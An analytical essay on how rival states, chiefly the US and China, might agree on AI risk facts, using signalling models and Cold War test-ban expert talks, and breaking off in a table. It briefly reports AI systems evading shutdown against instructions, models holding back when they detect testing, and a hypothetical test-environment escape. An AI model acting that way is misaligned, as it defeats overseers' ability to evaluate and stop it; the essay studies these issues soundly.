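# Shared scientific assessment of AI between rival states

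## What it means for rival states to agree on technical facts

A shared assessment is a statement of technical facts and uncertainties that experts or governments on both sides of a rivalry accept. It leaves open what to do about them. In 1958, experts from the American and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test, although their governments had not agreed to ban testing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), established in 1988, summarises research for governments that disagree about who should cut emissions. Scientists and officials are now attempting something similar for artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China, and in 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel for this purpose.

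A claim that Washington and Beijing "agree on AI risk" can mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each give the same AI model a hundred hacking tasks on a sealed practice network, and the model completes seventy in both. If both sides accept that figure, they agree on a measurement. Even this takes work, because a score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, software tools, number of attempts and computing power that the testers allow. If one laboratory allows one attempt per task and another allows ten, the first may record forty successes and the second seventy without either making a mistake.

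Agreeing on the explanation is harder. The American testers may conclude that the model can find weaknesses it has never seen before. The Chinese testers may suspect that it memorised the solutions, which were on the web when the developer gathered its training data. Or the model may have recognised that it was being tested and held back, in which case seventy is too low. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists both memorised answers and awareness of tests among the problems with current testing. Using new, private tasks helps with memorisation but does little about test awareness.

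To agree on how large the risk is, states need facts that testing the model can't provide, such as how many people would use it to attack a hospital or a power company, and how quickly those organisations repair their software. Two countries with different networks and different criminals could honestly give very different answers.

Another kind of agreement is on policy, in this case whether to restrict the model. A government may accept that the risk is high and still permit release, because it expects its own defenders to gain more than attackers do, or because it thinks the rival will release something similar anyway. The choice matters more for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for anyone to download. The United Nations panel describes a developer's ability to limit misuse of such a model as "almost none".

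Governments can also agree on a policy while sharing few of the beliefs behind it. One might restrict the hacking model because it fears criminals, and the other because it fears losing a military secret. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, though their governments had published no joint assessment of how AI behaves in nuclear command systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the agreement as a case of rivals acting together to reduce a risk.

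### Scientists, governments and what they say in public

Scientists can reach any of these agreements without their governments doing so, because scientific consensus means broad agreement among qualified researchers, and a government is free to ignore it. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts produced an international assessment of agricultural knowledge, and the United States, Canada and Australia, among others, rejected it. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions. That is probably right, but the experts also advocated agroecology and criticised industrial agriculture, so a government that disliked their policy views could not easily accept the facts separately.

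The new AI documents mostly record agreement among scientists. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the May 2026 meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers technical but not policy research. The UN panel has American, Chinese and Russian members, but they serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, and need not endorse every point in their report. By contrast, IPCC governments approve the summary of each report line by line with its authors, which makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later.

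Even a signed declaration is weak evidence of what officials believe, because states sign declarations for appearances and keep quiet about findings they take seriously. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by setting aside international declarations and reading what American and Chinese authorities and companies had written for domestic audiences. They coded 44 documents in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This finding is only suggestive. Documents written for domestic audiences are still public, so they too may be written for appearances. The researchers settled doubtful cases by discussion and did not formally measure how often coders agreed. They collected the documents in April 2024, and the American sample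 relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

A government can also be more cooperative in private than in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, September 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing limits on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting them.

### Frontier models and the countries that build them

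The UN panel describes an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. Developers of today's leading systems train one large model on text, images and code, and people then use it for many purposes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers call a system built on such a model an agent if it can plan and carry out a multi-step task using software tools, with little supervision.

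Frontier AI has no fixed threshold because the frontier moves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no minimum for model size or training computation. It includes specialised models, and robots that run on them, but leaves out military uses. The Singapore participants kept mainly to general-purpose systems and excluded self-driving cars. Because of such differences, two groups of experts can both report on "AI risk" after examining different systems.

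The United States and China dominate AI by almost any measure. The United Nations panel estimates that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries, including Russia, had the remaining 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The American lead over China is therefore five to one in computing power but less than two to one in notable models. Both figures may be correct, so an official can cite the first to show that China is far behind or the second to show that it is close behind. The estimate of computing power also covers only the machines that researchers know about.

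Because of this concentration, an understanding between two governments would cover most frontier AI. But neither government holds most of the facts. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. According to the panel, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The facts governments want to settle fall roughly under capabilities, misuse, loss of control and incidents. Evidence on capabilities is plentiful but quickly goes out of date. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which model is stronger. On misuse, governments mainly need to know how much a model adds to what a criminal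 or would-be weapon maker could do without it, and exam scores do not measure that directly.

Loss of control means that no one can direct or stop an AI system. The UN panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The World Internet Conference experts call loss of control a potentially catastrophic risk and stress how little anyone understands about what could trigger it. The two positions are compatible, but a government could cite the first to argue for acting quickly and the second to argue for waiting.

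Incidents look like the most concrete of the four. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither announcement of the channel, as quoted, defines an incident. The World Internet Conference experts define it as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. Read strictly, that definition excludes a model that escapes its test environment but does no damage, which may be the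 event the other government would most like to hear about.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Experts can agree on facts that no decision-maker ever uses. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) drew on cases from water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries to study why only some scientific advice affects decisions. They found that advice must meet three conditions to influence decisions. Its users must judge it scientifically sound (credibility). It must bear on a choice they face and arrive in time (salience). They must also regard the process as fair and think that it took their concerns into account (legitimacy).

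An assessment that falls seriously short on any one of these can fail even if it does well on the others. The countries that had joined the biodiversity convention were the main audience for the Global Biodiversity Assessment, but they largely ignored it because the assessors had pursued questions of little interest to them. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

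Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, treat credibility, relevance and legitimacy as judgements that each audience makes for itself. This is crucial between rivals, since the same report may be credible in Washington and suspect in Beijing. Their research team first expected a report's influence to depend mostly on its content, but came to think that the process of producing it mattered more. They argue that a report needs enough of all three qualities to have influence, but that these do not guarantee it. They offered this as a proposition for others to test, and their cases concern subjects such as climate, acid rain and groundwater, where states usually have less to hide than they do in AI.

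Raising one of the three can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders are more likely to suspect political interference. Scientists who shut officials out protect their own reputation but may write something that nobody in government needs. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) found the same conflicts in AI. An assessment limited to peer-reviewed research misses the most current evidence, much of which companies keep to themselves, but using company data means relying on firms with a stake in the result. A narrow focus on the dangers of advanced AI permits speed and depth, but it may put off countries such as China and France that want to build up their own industries. Widening the scope to satisfy them may make Britain and the United States feel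 that the discussion of risk has been diluted. Ireland's representative on the expert panel for a British-led report of 2024 did complain that its tone was "excessively negative".

Sometimes all three increase together. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers posed the questions for a computer model of their aquifer, government and university scientists built the model, and two local officials carried messages between the groups. Cash and colleagues judge that the arrangement met every condition. But the Nebraskans lived under one legal system and had go-betweens who answered to several of the parties, while rival states would have to find such a go-between or create the role.

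### Whether rivals should try

Pouget and colleagues argue that a shared scientific understanding has been a precondition for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though it does not guarantee cooperation. This is persuasive where a state must know how the technology behaves before it can tell which agreement would serve its interests. But the fact that an assessment came before an agreement does not show that the agreement would have failed without it, and the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons suggests that rivals can sometimes agree without one.

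Many scholars of international relations argue that interests come first and governments accept the facts that suit them. In Clark and colleagues' summary of this sceptical view, governments assume that other states produce information to manipulate them, and foreign science influences them least when security and economic stakes are high. Both are high in AI. On this view, the rejection of the agricultural assessment was normal. Clark and colleagues also describe conditions that make officials more receptive, such as recognising that their country's welfare depends on what other governments do, or a shock like the discovery of the ozone hole. Cleanly testing one view against the other would require a case in which a government changed course after an assessment while its interests stayed the same. Such cases are hard to identify because an assessment can change what a government believes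 its interests are.

Others worry that cooperation may itself give a rival an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues write that joint research on AI safety could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the side that is behind catch up, expose secrets, or let a hostile participant plant a backdoor in shared software. Tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons are especially awkward, since a good test draws on sensitive knowledge of those weapons. The researchers find that the danger depends on the subject, and that shared protocols and research into verification (technical means of checking a state's claims) may be suitable areas for cooperation. Agreeing on how to run a test may reveal much less than running it together on both governments' best models.

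## Why rivals doubt each other's evidence and when they can believe it

A government that receives test results from a rival has good reason to ask why the rival is sharing them. A country that is behind in AI would gain time if the leading country believed the next generation of models was too dangerous to train, and a country that is ahead would gain if others believed that catching up was hopeless. Either claim might be true, but a government would have a motive to make it even if it were false, so the other side discounts it.

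Economists have studied this problem mostly between advisers and clients, or sellers and buyers. Their results depend heavily on whether listeners can check what they are told.

### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on it without knowing it. The sender gives up nothing by sending a message, and the receiver can't check it.

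Suppose the sender is a government that knows how dangerous a new AI model is, on a scale x from 0 to 1. The receiver is a rival government deciding how tightly to restrict such models, on a matching scale y. Before it hears anything, the receiver considers every value of x equally likely. It wants its restrictions to match the danger exactly, while the sender wants them to be stricter by an amount b, the bias. Both sides know b. In the quadratic case, as Wolitzky (2024) calls it in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, the receiver's payoff is −(y − x)² and the sender's is −(y − x − b)².

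Even when b is small, the sender has a reason not to report x exactly. If b is 0.05 and the receiver takes reports at face value, a sender who knows that x is 0.40 will report 0.45 to get the restrictions it wants. A receiver who expects this will subtract 0.05, so the sender will report 0.50, and so on until exact figures mean nothing.

Vaguer messages can be believed. If the sender can say only "low", "medium" or "high", exaggerating means moving up a whole category, which may lead the receiver to choose a higher y than the sender wants. The messages are believable only if a sender whose x lies on the boundary between two of them has no preference between them. Since the receiver sets y to the midpoint of each message's range, the sender's preferred y at the boundary, x + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it.

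If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be greater than zero, N distinguishable messages require 2N(N − 1)b to be below 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the same limit in a slightly different form. With b = 0.05, the expression comes to 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the sender has at most three:

| Message | What it tells the receiver about x | Receiver's response y |
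|---|---|---|
| Low | Between 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | Between 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | Between 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

These coarse messages still cut the variance of x, a standard measure of the receiver's uncertainty, by about 81%. At b = 0.1, only two messages are possible, with the boundary at 0.3. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through this example. At b = 0.25 or more, not even two messages are possible, so the receiver learns nothing.

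These are upper limits. There is always another stable outcome in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make any of them informative. Rivals with fairly similar interests could get stuck there. Both would be worse off, on average, because Wolitzky shows that with these payoffs the sender and the receiver both benefit when messages carry more information.

The model is only an illustration when applied to states. Nobody has measured b, the gap between the two sides' interests, for Washington and Beijing. Real governments also have several aims at once, meet repeatedly, collect their own intelligence and may misjudge that gap. But in the model, a small conflict of interest can make exact claims unbelievable while rough ones remain believable. This is one reason to be wary of a rival's precise risk estimate without dismissing its general warnings.

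### Claims the receiver can check

The outcome is different if the sender can hide facts but can't lie about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and any label must be true. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Without a label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

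Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. By the same reasoning, if a government published safety results for five of its six leading models, its rivals would assume the worst about the sixth.

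This result holds only under strong conditions. Grossman assumes that buyers can verify a claim easily and objectively after the sale. They can check the weight of a diamond this way, but not a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because nobody has defined "best". Many claims about AI, such as "the model is under control", are closer to the doctor's. A rival can check a more specific claim, such as "the model solved 70 of these 100 tasks", if it has the tasks, the model and the test settings.

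Milgrom adds that the buyer must also be able to tell when the salesman is hiding something. In one case he analyses, the buyer can absorb only a few data points, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This protects a buyer who knows how many data points exist, but a government reading a rival's summary of ten evaluations may not know whether the rival ran ten or two hundred.

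Silence also becomes harder to interpret when the sender has a legitimate reason for it. Suppose a receiver thinks it equally likely that a rival's safety test went well or badly. If the rival withholds only bad results, the receiver can infer from silence that the test went badly. But suppose the rival would also withhold 40% of good results, because publishing them would expose military secrets or help someone build a weapon. Silence then raises the probability of a bad result from 50% to only about 71%, because the receiver can't tell whether the rival is hiding a bad result or protecting sensitive information. Much of the secrecy around AI has a plausible justification like this, so a rival's silence is weaker evidence than the missing label on Grossman's box.

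When buyers can't check quality, a seller in Grossman's model can offer a warranty against something easy to observe. A buyer can't inspect how well a car was built, but anyone can see that it has broken down. Governments could make similar promises, for example to admit foreign experts after a serious AI accident. But a car buyer can take the manufacturer to court, and a government has no comparable way to enforce a rival's promise.

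*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places statements on a continuum, from talk that can't be checked and carries no penalty for lying to disclosures that can be fully verified. Most statements between states fall between the two. Satellites could expose a false claim about a large data centre, but a false claim about how a model behaves in a closed laboratory may never be discovered. Better verification moves a claim closer to the verifiable end, even if it doesn't settle every doubt.

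### Experts who change what governments want

All of these models assume that each side knows its own interests. In the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argues that governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem often don't. They turn to experts to explain causes and consequences, and those explanations can change what officials think their country's interests are.

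Haas calls a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share policy aims, values that motivate their advice, beliefs about what causes the problem and standards for judging evidence. A profession alone does not qualify, since economists, for example, share training but not a view of what governments should do. A lobby does not qualify either, because members of an epistemic community should withdraw from the debate if new facts undermine their causal beliefs. The network can exist within one country, but Haas expects one that crosses borders to have a stronger and more lasting influence.

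Experts gain influence in stages. Officials first ask for advice because they are uncertain, often after a crisis. The experts then interpret the problem for them, and some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas can outlast the crisis. In Crawford and Sobel's model, experts may reduce b as well as tell a government the value of x. If scientists persuaded two governments that a runaway AI system in either country would endanger both, the governments might want more similar restrictions and have less reason to mislead each other.

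In the same issue, Adler (1992) traced the treaty system limiting missile defences to ideas that the American government took from arms control experts and used in negotiations with the Soviet Union. This is the kind of influence Haas describes, and here it shaped an agreement between military rivals. But expert agreement can also end cooperation. Haas cites international commodity negotiations that collapsed after new research suggested the participants would gain nothing from cooperating.

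One objection is that leaders choose experts who tell them what they want to hear. Haas accepts that leaders often seek advice to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it fails, and that they may use statistics as an excuse to wait. He replies that leaders in a crisis may not know which policy would serve them politically, and that experts brought in as cover sometimes steer policy towards their own aims. This can happen, but his argument doesn't show how often it does. Adler describes political selection among competing ideas, and found that the American arms control community was several factions united against common opponents. When experts are divided in this way, a government can easily choose the faction whose advice suits it.

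Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, points out another difficulty, which is that political cultures have different standards of evidence. Regulators in one country may expect a published numerical estimate that critics can challenge, while those in another may trust the judgement of an official committee. Haas cites her 1986 book *Risk Management and Political Culture* along with studies of pesticides, and concedes that states have often reacted differently to the same expert evidence.

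Haas replies that society shapes all expert advice, but not always in the same direction or permanently, so informed criticism can reduce the distortions over time. He mentions Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko, whose politically favoured theories eventually lost official support. But that correction took decades, and AI models can become obsolete within a year. Haas's definition also makes Jasanoff's objection harder to answer, because the experts set their own standards of evidence and he doubts that outsiders could always evaluate them. It would therefore help if scientists from rival countries agreed with their officials, before the results arrive, on what would count as convincing.

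Even a sincere consensus may be mistaken, and Haas says that epistemic communities do not necessarily produce truth. To test whether they influenced a decision, he recommends comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not, and looking at what officials believed before and after. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the theory had developed little and that most researchers still studied single cases, usually involving scientists.

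### What to look for in the cases

The economic models and Haas's theory suggest that rivals are more likely to believe evidence that comes from checkable data, mixed teams, statements against interest or trusted third parties.

Milgrom's caveat implies that a state checking a rival's published results also needs to know what the rival left out, because even accurate results may be a flattering selection. For an AI evaluation, the two sides could agree on the full list of tests beforehand, so that a missing result would be obvious, and then keep the original records of each attempt.

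Mixed teams help because each side can watch the other work, as American and Soviet scientists eventually did when they measured nuclear explosions together. Theory also gives some support to consulting both sides when their experts work separately. Lu (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model of advice from a biased expert to include several experts, who may make errors in what they observe. He found that the decision maker still learns only part of the truth, but benefits from consulting experts whose biases are small and opposite. The biases between rival governments may not be small. Scientists who know each other from private meetings, such as the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War, may differ less than the officials they advise, though they can also come to share blind spots.

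A statement against interest is more believable because the sender had little reason to invent it. In the worked example, the sender wants tighter restrictions, so "low" confines x to a range of 0.13, while "high" leaves a range of 0.53. Haas describes atmospheric scientists in the ozone negotiations who stuck to their findings although these hurt the immediate economic interests of the company that employed them. With AI, it can be hard to tell whether a statement is against the sender's interest. A developer that calls its own model dangerous may be making an admission that harms it, but it may also be advertising the model's power or hoping for rules that burden its competitors. An official who concedes that a rival's model is safer than expected is easier to believe, at least if that official has been arguing for tighter controls on it.

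Third parties can help even if they verify nothing. Blume and colleagues describe earlier work showing that an impartial mediator, who receives messages and passes on an altered or incomplete version, can make new outcomes possible. In their own model, a channel that sometimes garbles messages takes the mediator's place. It can let some information through when b is between 0.25 and 0.5, where direct talk conveys nothing. A receiver who suspects an error reacts less sharply to a "low" message, so the sender has less to fear from admitting that the danger is low. Diplomats are unlikely to want a deliberately unreliable channel, so a more practical arrangement would be for a third party to examine confidential test records and report only whether they support a government's claim. Both governments would have to trust it to keep their secrets and to understand the records, and few organisations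 could currently satisfy Washington and Beijing on both counts.

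## Expert conferences on detecting nuclear tests

In 1957, American and Soviet diplomats both suggested a ban on nuclear testing, but they disagreed about what should come first. Before signing anything, the Americans wanted a system for catching secret tests. The Soviet Union had long wanted the ban first, arguing that inspections without a treaty would help American spies. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that this was a political question, but accepted in May.

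The two governments expected different things from the meeting. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test-ban treaty), the Soviet side took this to mean that a ban would follow. The Americans wanted to find out whether a ban was feasible.

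### What the experts agreed in 1958

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officials, that the three Soviet allies added nothing of substance. The physicist James Fisk led the American delegates, one of whom opposed a test ban while another moderately favoured it. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, whereas the American State Department sent only three junior observers.

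The experts had to say whether instruments could detect violations of a test ban and, if so, what network would be needed. The Soviet delegates spent the first two days pressing the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and dropped the demand. After that the experts kept almost entirely to technical questions and agreed on four main methods of detection. They measured explosions in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.

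| Method | What the experts thought it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound waves | Locate a one-kiloton explosion in the air up to a height of 30 km or more, and detect small ones in the ocean from 10,000 km away | Meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances sometimes produce similar signals |
| Radioactive debris | Detect a one-kiloton explosion up to 10 km high from fallout 5 to 20 days later | The place and time remain uncertain unless aircraft collect samples sooner |
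| Radio signals | Detect explosions on or above the ground at long range | Beyond 1,000 km, lightning looks similar |
| Seismic waves | Detect explosions deep underground, which the other methods miss | Earthquakes look similar |

The need to tell underground explosions from earthquakes determined the size of the network. The experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first drop at some of them. The Western experts wanted a clear reading of this first movement from at least five stations.

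Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations could identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts, with existing earthquake stations filling the gaps. The Western experts objected that a government running its own stations could switch a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. William Penney, who led the British scientists, then proposed a network of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships. It was designed for explosions of five kilotons, and both sides accepted it.

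This network was supposed to identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small share of those equivalent to one kiloton. Each year, it would leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more that only an on-site inspection could identify. The Soviet estimate was 20 and the American estimate was 100, and the experts reported the range without resolving the disagreement. They also did not decide who would order an inspection. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger one, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

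Evidence changed minds at Geneva. Soviet scientists had calculated from theory the distance at which sound waves would reveal an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter distances, and the Soviet side accepted the Western draft with minor changes. The Soviet side took weeks to accept the use of aircraft to collect debris, evidently because it feared spying. It eventually agreed to each country flying its own planes over its territory with foreign observers on board. Scoville concluded that the Soviet side would give way if the West held to a sound technical position. That conclusion is a little one-sided, because Western experts also gave ground on how to detect high-altitude explosions after an argument of some ten hours.

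In their final report, the experts endorsed the network as technically feasible, but they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. The American and Soviet governments both asked the United Nations to circulate the report, according to the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958).

### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958, just before formal negotiations began, the United States set off several more underground nuclear explosions. In January 1959, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the Geneva network would reach its 90% target only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five.

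A small correction to the estimated strength of the Rainier explosion helped to undermine the conclusions of a seven-week conference. Seismologists had put its magnitude, a logarithmic measure of strength, at 4.25. They then decided that the best stations near it had given unusually high readings, and lowered the figure to 4.06, a change of less than half the stated margin of error of 0.4. Because weak earthquakes far outnumber strong ones, the lower magnitude meant that many more earthquakes resembled the explosion. New records also suggested that background noise hid the first movement of the ground more often than the experts had assumed.

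The physicist Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also argued that a country might hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity. The surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, which might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. In theory, a cavity could hide a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. An American government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. Trials with conventional explosives in 1960 supported the theory but found a reduction of less than 300-fold.

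The Soviet Union refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 it sent scientists to another meeting, Technical Working Group 2. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the meeting from the verbatim records. The American scientists had instructions to update the estimates of what the network could detect, but the Soviet agenda excluded this. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding document and dismissed the new findings as "views".

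The Soviet scientists objected first to the instruments. The Americans had used a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff, which differed slightly from the device specified in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph met that specification. The two sides also disagreed about which readings to trust. Seismic waves are weak at stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km away because a layer deep in the Earth spreads them out. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from this "shadow zone" as unreliable. His American counterpart, Carl Romney, kept them, which lowered the average magnitude.

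The delegations then fitted different formulas to the explosions. Romney proposed M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the magnitude of an explosion of Y kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and arrived at M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually put it at 3,000.

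Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of arms control, joined Latter, who opposed a test ban, in defending the cavity theory. Although the theory weakened the case for Bethe's own position, his support for it did not persuade the Soviet scientists. One argued that a big cavity would make essentially no difference, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. Barth writes that the Soviet scientists rejected the theory as speculation, while Richards and Zavales say they eventually accepted it in principle but doubted that it would work in practice.

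The meeting ended without a joint statement. The participants attached four annexes to an account of the proceedings. One contained a few agreed recommendations, and the other three gave the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations. Barth found that each scientist's position on the disputed questions matched his nationality. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions did not tell delegates to stress disagreement. Because there had been so few explosions, the data allowed several interpretations, and honest scientists could reach the conclusions that suited their governments.

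A formula based on later measurements, which seismologists published in 1981 for the Nevada test site, gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, about halfway between the two earlier formulas. The Soviet side was closer to the truth about whether monitoring could work. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but the true number proved to be about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1958 network, which was never built, would have performed far better than its designers claimed. They had data from more than 1,500 later underground tests, without which nobody in 1959 could have been so confident.

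The 1958 experts specified the detection network in detail but did not agree on a procedure for revising their conclusions. They could have decided in advance which instruments were acceptable, how to treat awkward readings, and how many new explosions would justify recalculating. Such rules might not have saved the agreement, because each government had so much at stake, but they would have made it harder to reject new data on a technicality.

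The evidence also came almost entirely from one side. The Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test, so its scientists were judging American tests recorded by American instruments. The Americans were just as wary of Soviet data. In 1960, Soviet scientists reported that 660 tons of conventional explosive in Kirgizia had shaken the ground as strongly as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would under the conditions of the Rainier test. But Latter refused to believe this without more details. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet result is what seismologists would now expect.

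The governments came close to a compromise in 1960 without settling the scientific dispute. Both sides proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which seismographs could measure directly, but they still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. In 1963 they avoided the problem by agreeing to a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

### A conference without a shared question

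Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva on 10 November 1958 to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had warned the president that the technical issues were too closely tied to military and political ones to study separately, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Minshull (1958) noted in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* that American officials were still debating in late September whether their delegates should discuss only inspection or also limits on military forces.

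In broadcasts that the CIA collected, the Soviet government insisted that measures against surprise attack were useless without steps towards disarmament. The delegates never agreed on an agenda and adjourned on 18 December without fixing a date to resume. The N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reports that the chief Soviet delegate, a deputy foreign minister, accused the West of wanting control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information.

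The experts on nuclear tests also had political differences, but they could work because both sides had accepted a question that measurements could help answer. A seismograph, for example, can help establish whether an explosion took place. Whether a bomber base exists for attack or for deterrence cannot be measured with any instrument, and inspecting such bases would have exposed the forces each side most wanted to protect.

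After the talks failed, Killian called for standing groups to carry out continuous study, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Fifteen years later, two Swedish researchers reached a similar conclusion about test detection.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

The 1959 dispute led to more funding for seismology. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic research in the field. Barth writes that the Defense Department increased government funding more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. One result was a network of about 125 stations around the world that all recorded in the same format.

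In July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman of Sweden's defence research establishment attended a meeting of seismologists at the disarmament talks in Geneva. According to Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, they left convinced that occasional meetings would achieve little and that experts needed to work together continuously, with a clear mandate from governments. In July 1976, the negotiating body that later became the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members included Americans, Russians, and scientists from other countries inside and outside the two Cold War blocs. Swedes chaired it and a Norwegian served as scientific secretary.

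The group's task was to design an international system for recording, exchanging and analysing seismic data. It did not have to decide whether governments should ban testing, or even whether a particular event was a nuclear explosion. It adopted its reports by consensus, but the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) put findings from individual countries in appendices that did not need general agreement. These appendices let countries record their differences without holding up the common text, whereas in 1959 the experts had been able to produce only separate annexes on the main questions.

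The group ran three large trials, which it called technical tests, or GSETT for short:

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 1984 | April to June 1991 | January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 133 by 1996 |
| Countries with stations | 37 | 34 | 49 by 1996 |
| Data exchanged | Readings of each signal | Readings and full recordings | Continuous recordings, plus others on request |
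| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Arlington, Virginia |

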